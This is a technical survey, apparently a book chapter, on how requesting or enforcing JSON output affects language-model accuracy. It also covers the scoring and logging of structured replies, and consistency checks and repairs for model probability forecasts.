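The dispute began in 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models did worse on reasoning problems when they had to reason inside a JSON record than when they could write freely. Many researchers blamed constrained decoding. dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software, replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair.

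A constrained JSON answer differs from a free one in two ways: the prompt asks for the format, and the software blocks tokens that would break it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in *The Format Tax*. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They ran the same format-requesting prompt with and without the constraint, and gave credit for correct answers even if the format was invalid.

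For the six open models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and the constraint lowered it by another 1.6. Thirty-nine combinations of model, task and format showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of them the request alone produced one. In the JSON comparison, accuracy averaged over several versions of the prompt was 61.5% with free text, 56.4% with a request for JSON and 54.3% with the constraint as well.

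The constraint had some large effects that don't show in these averages. On competition mathematics, SmolLM3-3B scored 11.9 points lower when asked for JSON, and 22.8 points lower when the format was also enforced.

Asking for JSON seems to make answers worse by changing how much the model writes before it answers. Structured answers were shorter than free-text ones in 71% of cases, and right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. About a quarter of the right free-text answers became wrong in a structured format. But Lee and colleagues ran each question only once at temperature 1, so some of those answers would also have changed in a second free-text run.

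Most of the newer commercial models did not have this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when asked for a structured format. With an enforced JSON schema, their accuracy changed by −2.0 to +7.6 points, depending on the task. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points when merely asked for a structured format. The test covered only four small or fast models from three companies, so the result may not hold for every commercial model, but it suggests that developers can fix the problem through training.

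The same models can still fail with a less common format. With XML enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same task. JSON is therefore the safer choice for anyone who enforces a format on a commercial model.

### What the equal-conditions proof covers

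Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree that the prompt causes most of the loss, and they go further. They prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy under equal conditions. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the constraint.
- The constraint permits the right answer.
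- At every step, at least one permitted token has a probability above zero.
- An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, even if its content is right.

Let *p* be the probability that the model writes the right answer without a constraint. Let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to that answer. With the constraint, the probability of the right answer becomes

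*p*/(*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …)

No *Z* can be greater than 1, so the result can't be smaller than *p*. If *p* is 0.27 and the two steps have *Z* values of 0.6 and 0.9, the probability rises to 0.27/(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.50.

The proof is correct, but its result depends heavily on the assumption about scoring. Suppose 2 is the right score in the earlier example of the judge choosing between 3 and 2. If a 2 in quotation marks counts as wrong, the constraint raises the probability of a right answer from 0.12 to 0.20. If the requester's software can also read the quoted 2, the constraint lowers that probability from 0.42 to 0.20.

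Strict scoring also explains most of the gains in the paper's JSON experiments, where the constraint made more replies readable but hardly changed how well the models solved the problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the constraint raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.1% to 71.8%. But only 58.7% of the unconstrained replies were readable under the strict rule, and the model got about 72% of those right (42.1/58.7). The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 91% without the constraint and 90.9% with it.

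Many of the unreadable replies contained a usable record. Some put free text before it, and others wrapped it in a code fence, the markers that set off code in a chat reply. Nguyen and colleagues counted both as failures because the prompt hadn't allowed them. This scoring is consistent with their proof, but a requester can remove a code fence with one line of code.

In practice, the reasoning changes too, because a schema enforced from the first token also constrains the text in which the model works out its answer. One of the paper's tasks was to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B got 2.0% right when it had to reason inside an enforced JSON record, and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and the software enforced JSON only for the final answer. The gap was much smaller for the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, which got 93.3% right when reasoning inside the JSON and 95.7% when reasoning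 freely.

A schema can also exclude the right answer, or the words a model would normally use for it. Nguyen and colleagues asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative, but blocked those two words and allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. A schema can exclude the right answer itself if it accepts only whole numbers when the rubric allows 3.5, or if it lists election candidates without "none of the above".

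Ruling out impossible answers can improve accuracy. When the software required exactly four letters in the names task, Llama 3 8B's accuracy with free reasoning rose from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the JSON format alone made no difference. In one example, a model listed the letters o, y, a, a but then wrote "oya", and the length rule restored the missing letter. Restricting a rating to 0 to 4 is a weaker rule of this kind, because it prevents a 5 but can't help a model choose between a 2 and a 3.

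The proof is about the chance of producing one exact right answer. It doesn't cover forecasts, because a question about the probability of a launch has no exact right answer. A mask that shifts forecasts from 0.6 to 0.7 could improve or worsen the Brier score.

### Larger losses from the constraint

Verma found a much larger effect of the constraint for one model. The test used 200 GSM8K problems and five runs per condition, with extended reasoning turned off:

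| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON helped two of the models and lowered the third's score by 3.4 points. Adding the constraint then lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a less certain figure) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

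In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B solved only 27.2% of the problems in the free-text condition. Extended reasoning was turned on there, and the model reached the length limit before it could answer. Anyone comparing formats should check how many replies were cut off, since the effect of cut-offs can look like an effect of the format.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested smaller models on simple puzzles, using a schema with a field for the answer but none for reasoning. Across three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, enforcing the schema lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the right answers given without enforcement were in broken JSON. Counting only right answers in usable records, the share was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, did better with enforcement because it was very bad at producing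 JSON without it.

In Ray's most striking result, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Enforcing the JSON schema lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Broken JSON can't explain the drop, because every reply was valid JSON with or without the constraint. In 102 of the 104 entries that were wrong with the schema enforced, the only error was the meeting length, for example 180 minutes where the request was for 30.

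The proof rules out a real drop like this when the two conditions are otherwise equal, so something else must have differed between them. Ray doesn't establish the cause, but the software may have blocked some valid records. Constrained decoding software often requires a particular spacing and field order, which programs that check JSON normally ignore.

Enforcing a schema can also make larger models less accurate. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which tested models on producing records such as orders and invoices, enforcing a schema lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised that of a weaker model from 0% to 75%. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), it made little difference to GPT-OSS 120B, which interpreted customers' orders correctly 83.0% of the time when the prompt only requested JSON and 81.3% with an enforced schema.

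### What reconciles the results

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the schemas and the scoring:

| Study | Does the schema have room for reasoning? | Does a right answer in an invalid format count? | Change from adding the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, open models | Yes | Yes | −1.6 points on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GSM8K | Yes | No | +0.4 to +86.7 points |
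| Ray, puzzles | No | Yes | −8.7 points |
| Ray, puzzles | No | No | −1.0 points |
| Verma, GSM8K | Not stated | Not stated | −1.2 to −25.3 points |

The 86.7-point gain was for Gemma 2 9B. Without the constraint, almost none of its replies passed the strict rule, so more lenient scoring would probably remove most of that gain.

When a prompt asks for JSON, a model can still work through the problem first and put the record at the end. If software enforces an answer-only schema from the first token, the model has no room to write out its reasoning. This could explain Verma's result for Llama-3.1-8B, but the chapter doesn't include the schema or the prompt.

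Asking for JSON raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.2 points in Verma's test but lowered it by about 9 points on the harder mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues used. Extended reasoning was off in both tests. The difference remains unexplained, though the difficulty of the problems and the wording of the prompts may both have contributed. The Hermes result and Ray's calendar result are also unexplained, so nobody can predict the effect on a new model from its size or from another model's results.

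### Putting the reason before the score

The sample records at the start put the number first, so the written reason could only justify a choice the model had already made. A better record for the flood claim looks like this:

```
{"item_id": "claim-17",
 "reason": "Error fell in 7 of 10 floods, so not consistently.",
 "score": 3}
```

The fields have to be in the same order in the prompt and the schema, because the software that enforces a schema often follows the schema's order.

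Asking for the reasons before the score, or after it, can change ratings a lot. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), an early version of GPT-4 rated 25 sets of dialogues and returned its ratings as JSON. The average score was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. Removing some special scoring rules from the prompt shrank the gap, perhaps because the model had been using its reasons to apply those rules. These averages don't show which order gave better ratings.

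Tasks with known answers provide better evidence. In a small test of four models, Ray found that the models answered 26.8% of questions correctly with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that put a rationale before the answer, and 40.7% when they solved the problem freely and formatted the answer afterwards. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a template that had helped models with a reasoning puzzle, and found that the benefit disappeared when a longer prompt made them state the conclusion first.

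But reasoning first doesn't always help. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a vision model had to choose the right statement about an image. Putting the answer first changed 39 of 500 choices, correcting 29 errors and introducing 8. The researchers think that writing about a wrong statement can make the model more likely to choose it. In *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a test with visual puzzles, reasoning first raised one model's score by almost 9 points, lowered another's by about 4 and left two others essentially unchanged.

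When the reasoning comes first, the model may also never reach the answer, as happened in 3.2% of one model's replies in the HALDETECT study. The request should allow enough tokens for both fields, and the software should record a missing score as missing, never as zero.

The order probably matters less for models that reason before the visible answer, because they do most of the work before they start writing it. The reason field is still useful to anyone checking the score, and putting it first requires nothing extra.

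The name of a field can also affect the answer. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) changed only the field names in an enforced schema, using a name that invited step-by-step reasoning. This improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics but substantially reduced Llama-3.2-3B's. Renaming a field halfway through a project therefore changes the prompt and needs testing like any other prompt change.

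### Converting the answer in a second request

Lee and colleagues found that using two requests instead of a single structured request recovered most of the accuracy that open models lost. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened significantly in 2. Letting the model reason at length before writing the record improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11. Two requests use roughly twice as many tokens.

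The second request may do more than copy the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B scored about 8 points higher on science questions after the conversion than with free text alone. Copying can't correct a wrong answer, so either the scoring software had missed some right answers in the free text, or the model solved some of the questions again during the conversion.

If the converting model makes the forecast or rating again, it records its own opinion, based on another model's argument, instead of the original answer. The instruction "Don't rate the claim again" in the example is meant to prevent this, but it is safer to compare the numbers as well. If the free answer ends with "Final score: 3", ordinary software can read the 3 and reject a record that contains anything else. The second request is then often unnecessary.

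The free answer should contain one final number in the right units. "Between 60% and 70%" leaves the converting model to choose a value, and "3 to 1 in favour" requires it to calculate a probability of 0.75.

People who run their own models can get a similar benefit from one request. In the method that did best in most of the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the model reasons freely and the software enforces JSON only after the reasoning ends. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. Users of a commercial service can ask for free reasoning followed by a JSON record on the last line, and have software read that line.

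### Tests on forecasts and ratings

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, logic puzzles and other tasks with definite answers. No published test seems to compare the accuracy of forecasts given in JSON with that of forecasts given in free text, so forecasting researchers have chosen formats without that evidence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) had models answer in free text and used GPT-4o mini to extract the probability, because of concerns that structured output would harm reasoning. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asked for a single JSON record with a rationale of two or three sentences before the probabilities.

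Ratings have a little more evidence, and it doesn't show that JSON generally makes them worse. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a JSON prompt with a separate entry for each metric raised one judge's agreement score by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a free-form prompt. A second judge's score rose by 3.9 points on easy items and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 on hard ones. Listing the metrics separately may have helped as much as the format did. Turning on extended reasoning changed the second judge's agreement by at most 0.2 points, so this kind of rating may not need the long reasoning that a strict format can disrupt.

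*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether an emotional story would sway eight models that had to approve or deny requests. The story lowered the approval rate by 0.8 points with free text and 0.5 points with JSON, though either change could be due to chance. The story's effect didn't differ noticeably between the two formats, but the test didn't measure whether the decisions were right.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends that all tests of judge models enforce a schema for the verdict and keep the reasoning before it. The paper adopted this format after replies from a judge with a very small reasoning allowance caused reading errors. This is a sensible default for ratings and forecasts from recent commercial models, since JSON appears to reduce accuracy only slightly for most of these models and unreadable replies are a nuisance.

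A small or open model is worth testing on the actual task. The requester can take 200 items with human labels and send each one six times, asking twice for free text, twice for JSON and twice with an enforced schema. The software should read the number wherever it appears in the reply, so that formatting differences don't affect the comparison of judgement, and record the share of unreadable replies in a separate column. If scores from the enforced schema agree with the human labels less well than scores from the JSON request, the requester can first try adding a reason field before the score, and next try letting the model reason freely and give the JSON record at the end.

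## Checking the record that comes back

A record can be perfect JSON and still contain a useless forecast. Checks fall into four layers, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. The text parses, meaning that software can read it as JSON.
2. The record fits the schema.
3. The values in the record make sense together.
4. The values agree with the model's answers to related questions.

Passing the first two layers is little evidence that the content is correct. When Ray enforced a schema on small models solving puzzles, the share of replies that fitted the schema rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that fitted it and gave a wrong answer also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%.

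### A valid record with three mistakes

This schema is for a fuller Starship forecast. It covers the possible situations on 1 May 2023 and the number of days from 17 April to lift-off:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
  "reason":      {"type": "string"},
  "p_flown":     {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1},
  "p_waiting":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1},
  "p_destroyed": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1},
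  "p_other":     {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1},
  "days_5th":    {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
  "days_50th":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
  "days_95th":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}},
 "required": ["reason", "p_flown", "p_waiting", "p_destroyed",
              "p_other", "days_5th", "days_50th", "days_95th"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The question's ID is missing on purpose. The requester's software can add it afterwards, so the model has no chance to miscopy it. The following invented record fits the schema:

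```
{"reason": "The valve fault makes a launch before May unlikely.",
 "p_flown": 0.70, "p_waiting": 0.45,
 "p_destroyed": 0.03, "p_other": 0.02,
 "days_5th": 2, "days_50th": 9, "days_95th": 6}
```

It contains three mistakes:

| Mistake | Rule that catches it | What applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 95th percentile (6 days) is below the 50th (9 days) | 5th ≤ 50th ≤ 95th | Code |
| The four probabilities sum to 1.20 | The sum is between 0.99 and 1.01 | Code |
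| The reason calls a launch unlikely, but its probability is 0.70 | Someone who reads only the reason puts the probability on the same side of 50% | A person or a second model |

JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, mostly has rules for single fields, such as a number's range, a list's length or the permitted values. It also has an if-then rule, which can require an empty probability whenever a status field contains "refused". It has no rule for adding numbers or comparing two of them, so the first two checks in the table need ordinary code. The third needs judgement, which a second model can provide cheaply. That model will make mistakes too, so it should flag records for review and not change the numbers.

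Code can also check the percentiles against the probabilities. The deadline is 13 days after 17 April, so a median of 9 days implies at least a 50% chance of lift-off in time, which is consistent with the 0.70. A median of 20 days would imply at most a 50% chance, which is inconsistent with the 0.70 even if the percentiles were in order and the probabilities summed to 1.

A different design can move one of these rules into the schema. The model could give the 5th percentile, the increase from there to the 50th, and the increase from the 50th to the 95th. A minimum of 0 for each field then guarantees that the percentiles are in order. This design changes what the model has to write, so it needs testing.

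### How fully services enforce a schema

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six systems for constrained decoding. They counted how many schemas each system accepted and how many led to valid output. These are some of the results for medium-sized schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub:

| System | Schemas accepted | Schemas with valid output | Valid output, as a share of accepted schemas |
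|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

OpenAI's service used a stronger model than the systems in the other rows, so its results aren't directly comparable. It rejected most of the schemas but rarely failed on those it accepted. Outlines accepted many schemas and then often ran out of time. XGrammar tended to let invalid records through. These failures are harder to notice than a rejected schema, because the software produces no error message when it ignores a rule. In separate tests of 45 JSON Schema features, XGrammar allowed at least one invalid record for 38 features, compared with one feature for Guidance.

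Support has improved since then. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists number ranges, text patterns and list lengths among the supported rules, though not for models that customers have trained further. All fields must be required, but a field can allow "null", the JSON value for missing data. Databricks' *Structured outputs* describes a more limited service, which allows at most 64 fields and doesn't enforce limits on list length. A schema that requires exactly three percentiles would therefore work on OpenAI's service, but Databricks' service could return two or four. Checking every record with a separate validator, such as Python's free jsonschema library, removes this dependence on the provider.

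OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that, at the feature's launch, a model using it matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, while an older model did so in less than 40%. Getting the values right is much harder. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites ExtractBench, a test in which leading models filled in schemas from 35 PDF documents, with 12,867 fields in total. Only 4.6% of the fields passed. A forecast record has far fewer fields, but a high rate of valid records is still no evidence that their values are accurate.

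### Failures are data

A failed reply may be incomplete, unreadable or a refusal. Counting it as a wrong answer confuses the model's ability with the software's settings. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the limit on reply length. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the replies were cut off and accuracy was 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were cut off and accuracy was 93.2%.

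The code that extracts the answer from a reply can greatly affect measured accuracy. Verma scored the same set of replies with three rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. It's worth reading a few dozen of the failures before blaming a model or a prompt for a bad score.

Dropping failed replies causes a different problem, because failures rarely fall at random. Suppose a test has 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones. Prompt A leads the model to refuse 2 of the easy questions and 18 of the hard ones, perhaps because the hard ones concern wars and deaths. Prompt B leads to no refusals, and its forecasts are slightly better on both kinds of question:

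| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on easy questions | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Brier score on hard questions | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Questions answered | 80 | 100 |
| Average over all answered questions | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Average over the 80 questions that both answered | 0.130 | 0.120 |

In the fourth row, prompt A seems better because the refusals removed most of its hard questions. Comparing the prompts on the same 80 questions ranks them correctly, assuming the scores within each group are typical. The refusal rate belongs beside the score, since a prompt that leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered may be useless however good its other forecasts are. The requester could instead count each refusal as a forecast of 0.5, which gives prompt A a score of 0.154, slightly worse than prompt B's 0.150. The requester should choose this rule before looking at the results.

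On OpenAI's service, a refusal arrives in a separate field because it doesn't have to fit the schema, so software that reads only the record will miss it. OpenAI also warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values. Permitting "null" for the probability, and telling the model in the prompt when to use it, gives the model a way to decline and avoids some invented forecasts.

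Retries can bias results too. Suppose a model answers 0.8 in half of its runs and 0.3 in the other half, so the average is 0.55. Its arguments for 0.3 are longer, and half of them hit the length limit. If the software retries until it gets a complete record, two thirds of the stored answers will be 0.8 and the average will be 0.63. Raising the length limit would fix this. Retrying after a network error doesn't cause this bias, because the error has nothing to do with the answer. Ray also points out that retries can repair broken JSON but can't correct a wrong answer in a valid record.

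Silent repairs are the hardest to detect afterwards. A common one is to divide any probability above 1 by 100, so that 70 becomes 0.70. But if the model is answering in percentages, "1" means 1%, and this code will store it as certainty. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 1 instead of 0.0001. Rescaling probabilities to sum to 1 can also change a correct value. The four probabilities in the Starship record sum to 1.20, so rescaling turns the 0.70 for lift-off into 0.58, which introduces an error if the model's only mistake was to write 0.45 for "waiting" instead of 0.25.

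### What to log

It costs almost nothing to store everything, and a failure that nobody recorded can't be analysed later. For each attempt, including failed ones, the log should contain:

- the question's ID, the number of the attempt and the time
- the exact model version, the full prompt and the schema
- the settings, including effort, temperature and length limit
- the complete reply before any software has changed it
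- why the reply ended (finished, cut off, blocked or refused) and how many tokens it used
- the result of each check, by name
- the original value and the repaired value, if the software changed anything

If the original replies are saved, a requester who finds a bug in the checking code can run the corrected code on them without paying for new ones. A report based on these records should give, for each prompt, the share of first attempts that failed and the reasons they failed.

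### The complement test

The fourth layer compares answers to different questions. The simplest version is the complement test, which requests probabilities for a claim and its exact opposite separately and checks whether they sum to 1.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, applied the test to simulations of how opinions spread. In these simulations, a model plays a group of people. Each person has a probability for some claim, learns their neighbours' probabilities, and then gives a new one. For the opposite claim, they changed every probability *p* in the prompt to 1 − *p*, so that both prompts contained the same information. Across 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation, the paired answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, summed to 1.18 on average.

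The average sum can hide errors because pairs that sum to more than 1 cancel out pairs that sum to less. On 24 real claims that fact-checkers had refuted, Qwen's pairs summed to 1.02 on average, but their average distance from 1 was 0.29. The requester can catch these errors by working out each pair's distance from 1 before averaging.

The researchers then tested Qwen, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The complement gaps were two to ten times as large as the changes from rewording a claim without changing its meaning. A prompt can therefore pass a paraphrase test but fail a complement test. The failures were concentrated in some questions. When the prompt included evidence of the outcome, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs of probabilities summed to exactly 1.

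For these models, the inconsistency was mostly systematic. Averaging 80 answers to each request reduced Llama's gap only from 0.184 to 0.168. Larger models are also inconsistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the root-mean-square gap for single answers from GPT-5.1 was about 0.22. Telling the small models that the two outcomes were complementary made Gemma more consistent but increased Qwen's gap by about 0.1 when there was no evidence in the prompt.

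Trouble with negation may explain part of the problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tested models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after they had correctly answered the ordinary version in a separate request. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) found that most of 29 models leaned towards Yes or No regardless of the question's logic. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between equivalent negations, such as "not correct" and "incorrect". A lean towards Yes would raise both probabilities in a complement test and push their sum above 1. But neither "the token is red" nor "the token is blue" contains a negation, so negation can't be the only cause.

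The two claims must also be exact opposites. "Starship will still be on the pad on 1 May" is not the opposite of "Starship will lift off before 1 May", because both would be false if the rocket exploded on the pad. Their probabilities can therefore correctly sum to less than 1.

### Repairing a pair

If *q*₀ is the probability of the claim and *q*₁ the probability of its opposite, the repaired probability of the claim is

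*R* = (*q*₀ + 1 − *q*₁)/2

and the opposite gets 1 − *R*. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.48 to its opposite, which sum to 1.18. The second answer implies a probability of 0.52 for the claim. The average of 0.70 and 0.52 is 0.61, so the repaired pair is 0.61 and 0.39.

This is the same as averaging two forecasts, so the repaired forecast's Brier score can't be worse than the average of the two original scores. If the pair sums to 1 + δ, the score improves by δ²/4, which is 0.0081 when δ is 0.18. If the claim is true, the originals score 0.09 and 0.2304, which average 0.1602, and the repaired forecast scores 0.1521.

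However, the original forecast of 0.70 scored 0.09, much better than the repaired forecast. The guarantee covers only the average score of the two wordings. Someone who knows from resolved questions that one wording gives better forecasts may do best to use it alone. When Imel and Qi fed repaired answers back into the simulation for five rounds, the repair improved the average score for all three models, but only one model scored better than it had with the better of its two original wordings. The repair also doubles the number of requests.

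A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes every complement test, since 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1. Its Brier score is always 0.25, and its forecasts contain no information. So passing the test is not evidence of skill, and a prompt that makes a model more cautious can bring the sums closer to 1 without improving the forecasts.

### Consistency across related questions

Other rules of probability are harder to satisfy with a constant answer. Researchers already had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast opposite and reworded questions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* extended the idea to ten rules and tested whether models that break them less also forecast better. The researchers used two sets of resolved questions, one from forecasting platforms and one that a model had written from news articles. These are the correlations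 between models' inconsistency and their Brier scores:

| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Both | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
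| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A high positive correlation means that the more consistent models were also more accurate. The complement test was an unreliable guide to accuracy because its correlation changed sign between the two sets. The conditional check was the best guide. Under this check, a model that gives a 60% chance that a bill passes one chamber, and a 50% chance that it becomes law if it passes that chamber, should give a 30% chance that both happen.

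Answering 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional check, a three-event version of that check, and a rule for "A or B". On the news questions, these three had the highest correlations, between 0.63 and 0.75. This suggests that a useful check is one a model can't pass by staying near 50%, although the "A or B" rule had a correlation of only 0.20 on the platform questions.

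Even good models often broke the rules. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the complement test on more than half of the pairs. A pair failed if its probabilities were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60% for two opposite events. Contradictions seem to be less common among the outcomes of a single event, where *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on consistency checks.

Combining many rules into one measure requires a common unit, and researchers often use bets. If a model's probabilities contradict each other, someone betting at the matching odds could place a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that raising the stakes can increase this profit without limit, so the existence of a guaranteed profit alone doesn't show how serious a contradiction is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar,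 2026) therefore limits the total stake to 1 and calculates the largest guaranteed profit.

In one example, a model forecast a share's next-day return. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one, although the first two sum to 0.7833. Someone betting at these probabilities who stakes a third on each of the first two events and a third against the combined event gains (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the return turns out to be.

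Across 15 models, consistency, measured by average guaranteed profit, ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency and only 32 in Brier score. Consistency is therefore a sensitive measure, and it can be calculated before outcomes are known.

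Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy when comparing prompts than when comparing models. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the two can go together without either causing the other. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, adding a news headline about the company made one model's forecasts less consistent, but a headline may still contain useful information. Irrelevant details raised inconsistency as much as tenfold, which is a good reason to leave them out.

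Forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't reliably make them accurate either. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules and found no reliable gain in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compared several repairs on GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors of sums | Change in errors of order |
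|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Have an untrained model reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Have a trained model reconcile the forecasts, using their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy the least. The trained model did best, but its gain fell to 2.7% without the written reasoning. An example in the paper shows why the numbers alone can't tell us whether a repair improves each forecast. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the repair has made the first forecast worse, since it was exactly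 right, but the pair as a whole is still closer to the truth.

A contradiction is therefore most useful as a sign that at least one answer needs another look. The requester can read the reasons for both, check whether the model misread a deadline or a negation, and repeat each request a few times. If the contradiction remains and the numbers have to add up, as in a published table, software can move them to the nearest consistent values and keep the originals in the log.

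## Telling drawn-out knowledge from a moved number

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and could use, whether or not a given prompt brings it out. For example, a model's training data may have covered many delayed rocket launches, yet the model may not use them in its Starship forecast. A prompt draws out latent knowledge if it leads the model to take the delays into account without listing them, because a list would give the model new information.

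A better Brier score can come from either of these, or just from moving the numbers. Suppose three prompts produce forecasts for the same 100 events, of which 35 happen:

| Prompt | Forecasts | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 for 50 events (25 happen), 0.4 for 50 (10 happen) | 0.245 | 0.205 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.5 for 50 events (25 happen), 0.2 for 50 (10 happen) | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.66 |
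| C | 0.6 for 50 events (30 happen), 0.1 for 50 (5 happen) | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.77 |

Recalibration replaces each forecast with the share of events given that forecast that happened, so every 0.7 from prompt A becomes 0.5. Prompt B's lead over A then disappears because both prompts sort the events in the same way, while prompt C keeps its lead because it better separates the events that happened from those that didn't. One prompt draws out more knowledge than another if its answers still separate events better after recalibration and the extra information came from the model. The requester should work out the recalibration on one set of resolved questions and compare the prompts on another.

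### Six explanations for a better score

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The average moved in a direction that suits the questions | Recalibrate both prompts on other resolved questions | The gain disappears |
| The model refuses less often | Compare the prompts only on questions that both answered | The gain disappears |
| Luck | Repeat the comparison on new questions | The gain disappears |
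| The training data or search results contain the outcomes | Use questions that opened after the training cutoff, with news saved on the opening day | The gain disappears |
| The model does more computation before it answers | Replace its reasoning with meaningless text of the same length | Much of the gain remains |
| The model recalls useful facts | Turn reasoning off and put the recalled facts in the prompt | The gain remains, and is larger than with meaningless text |

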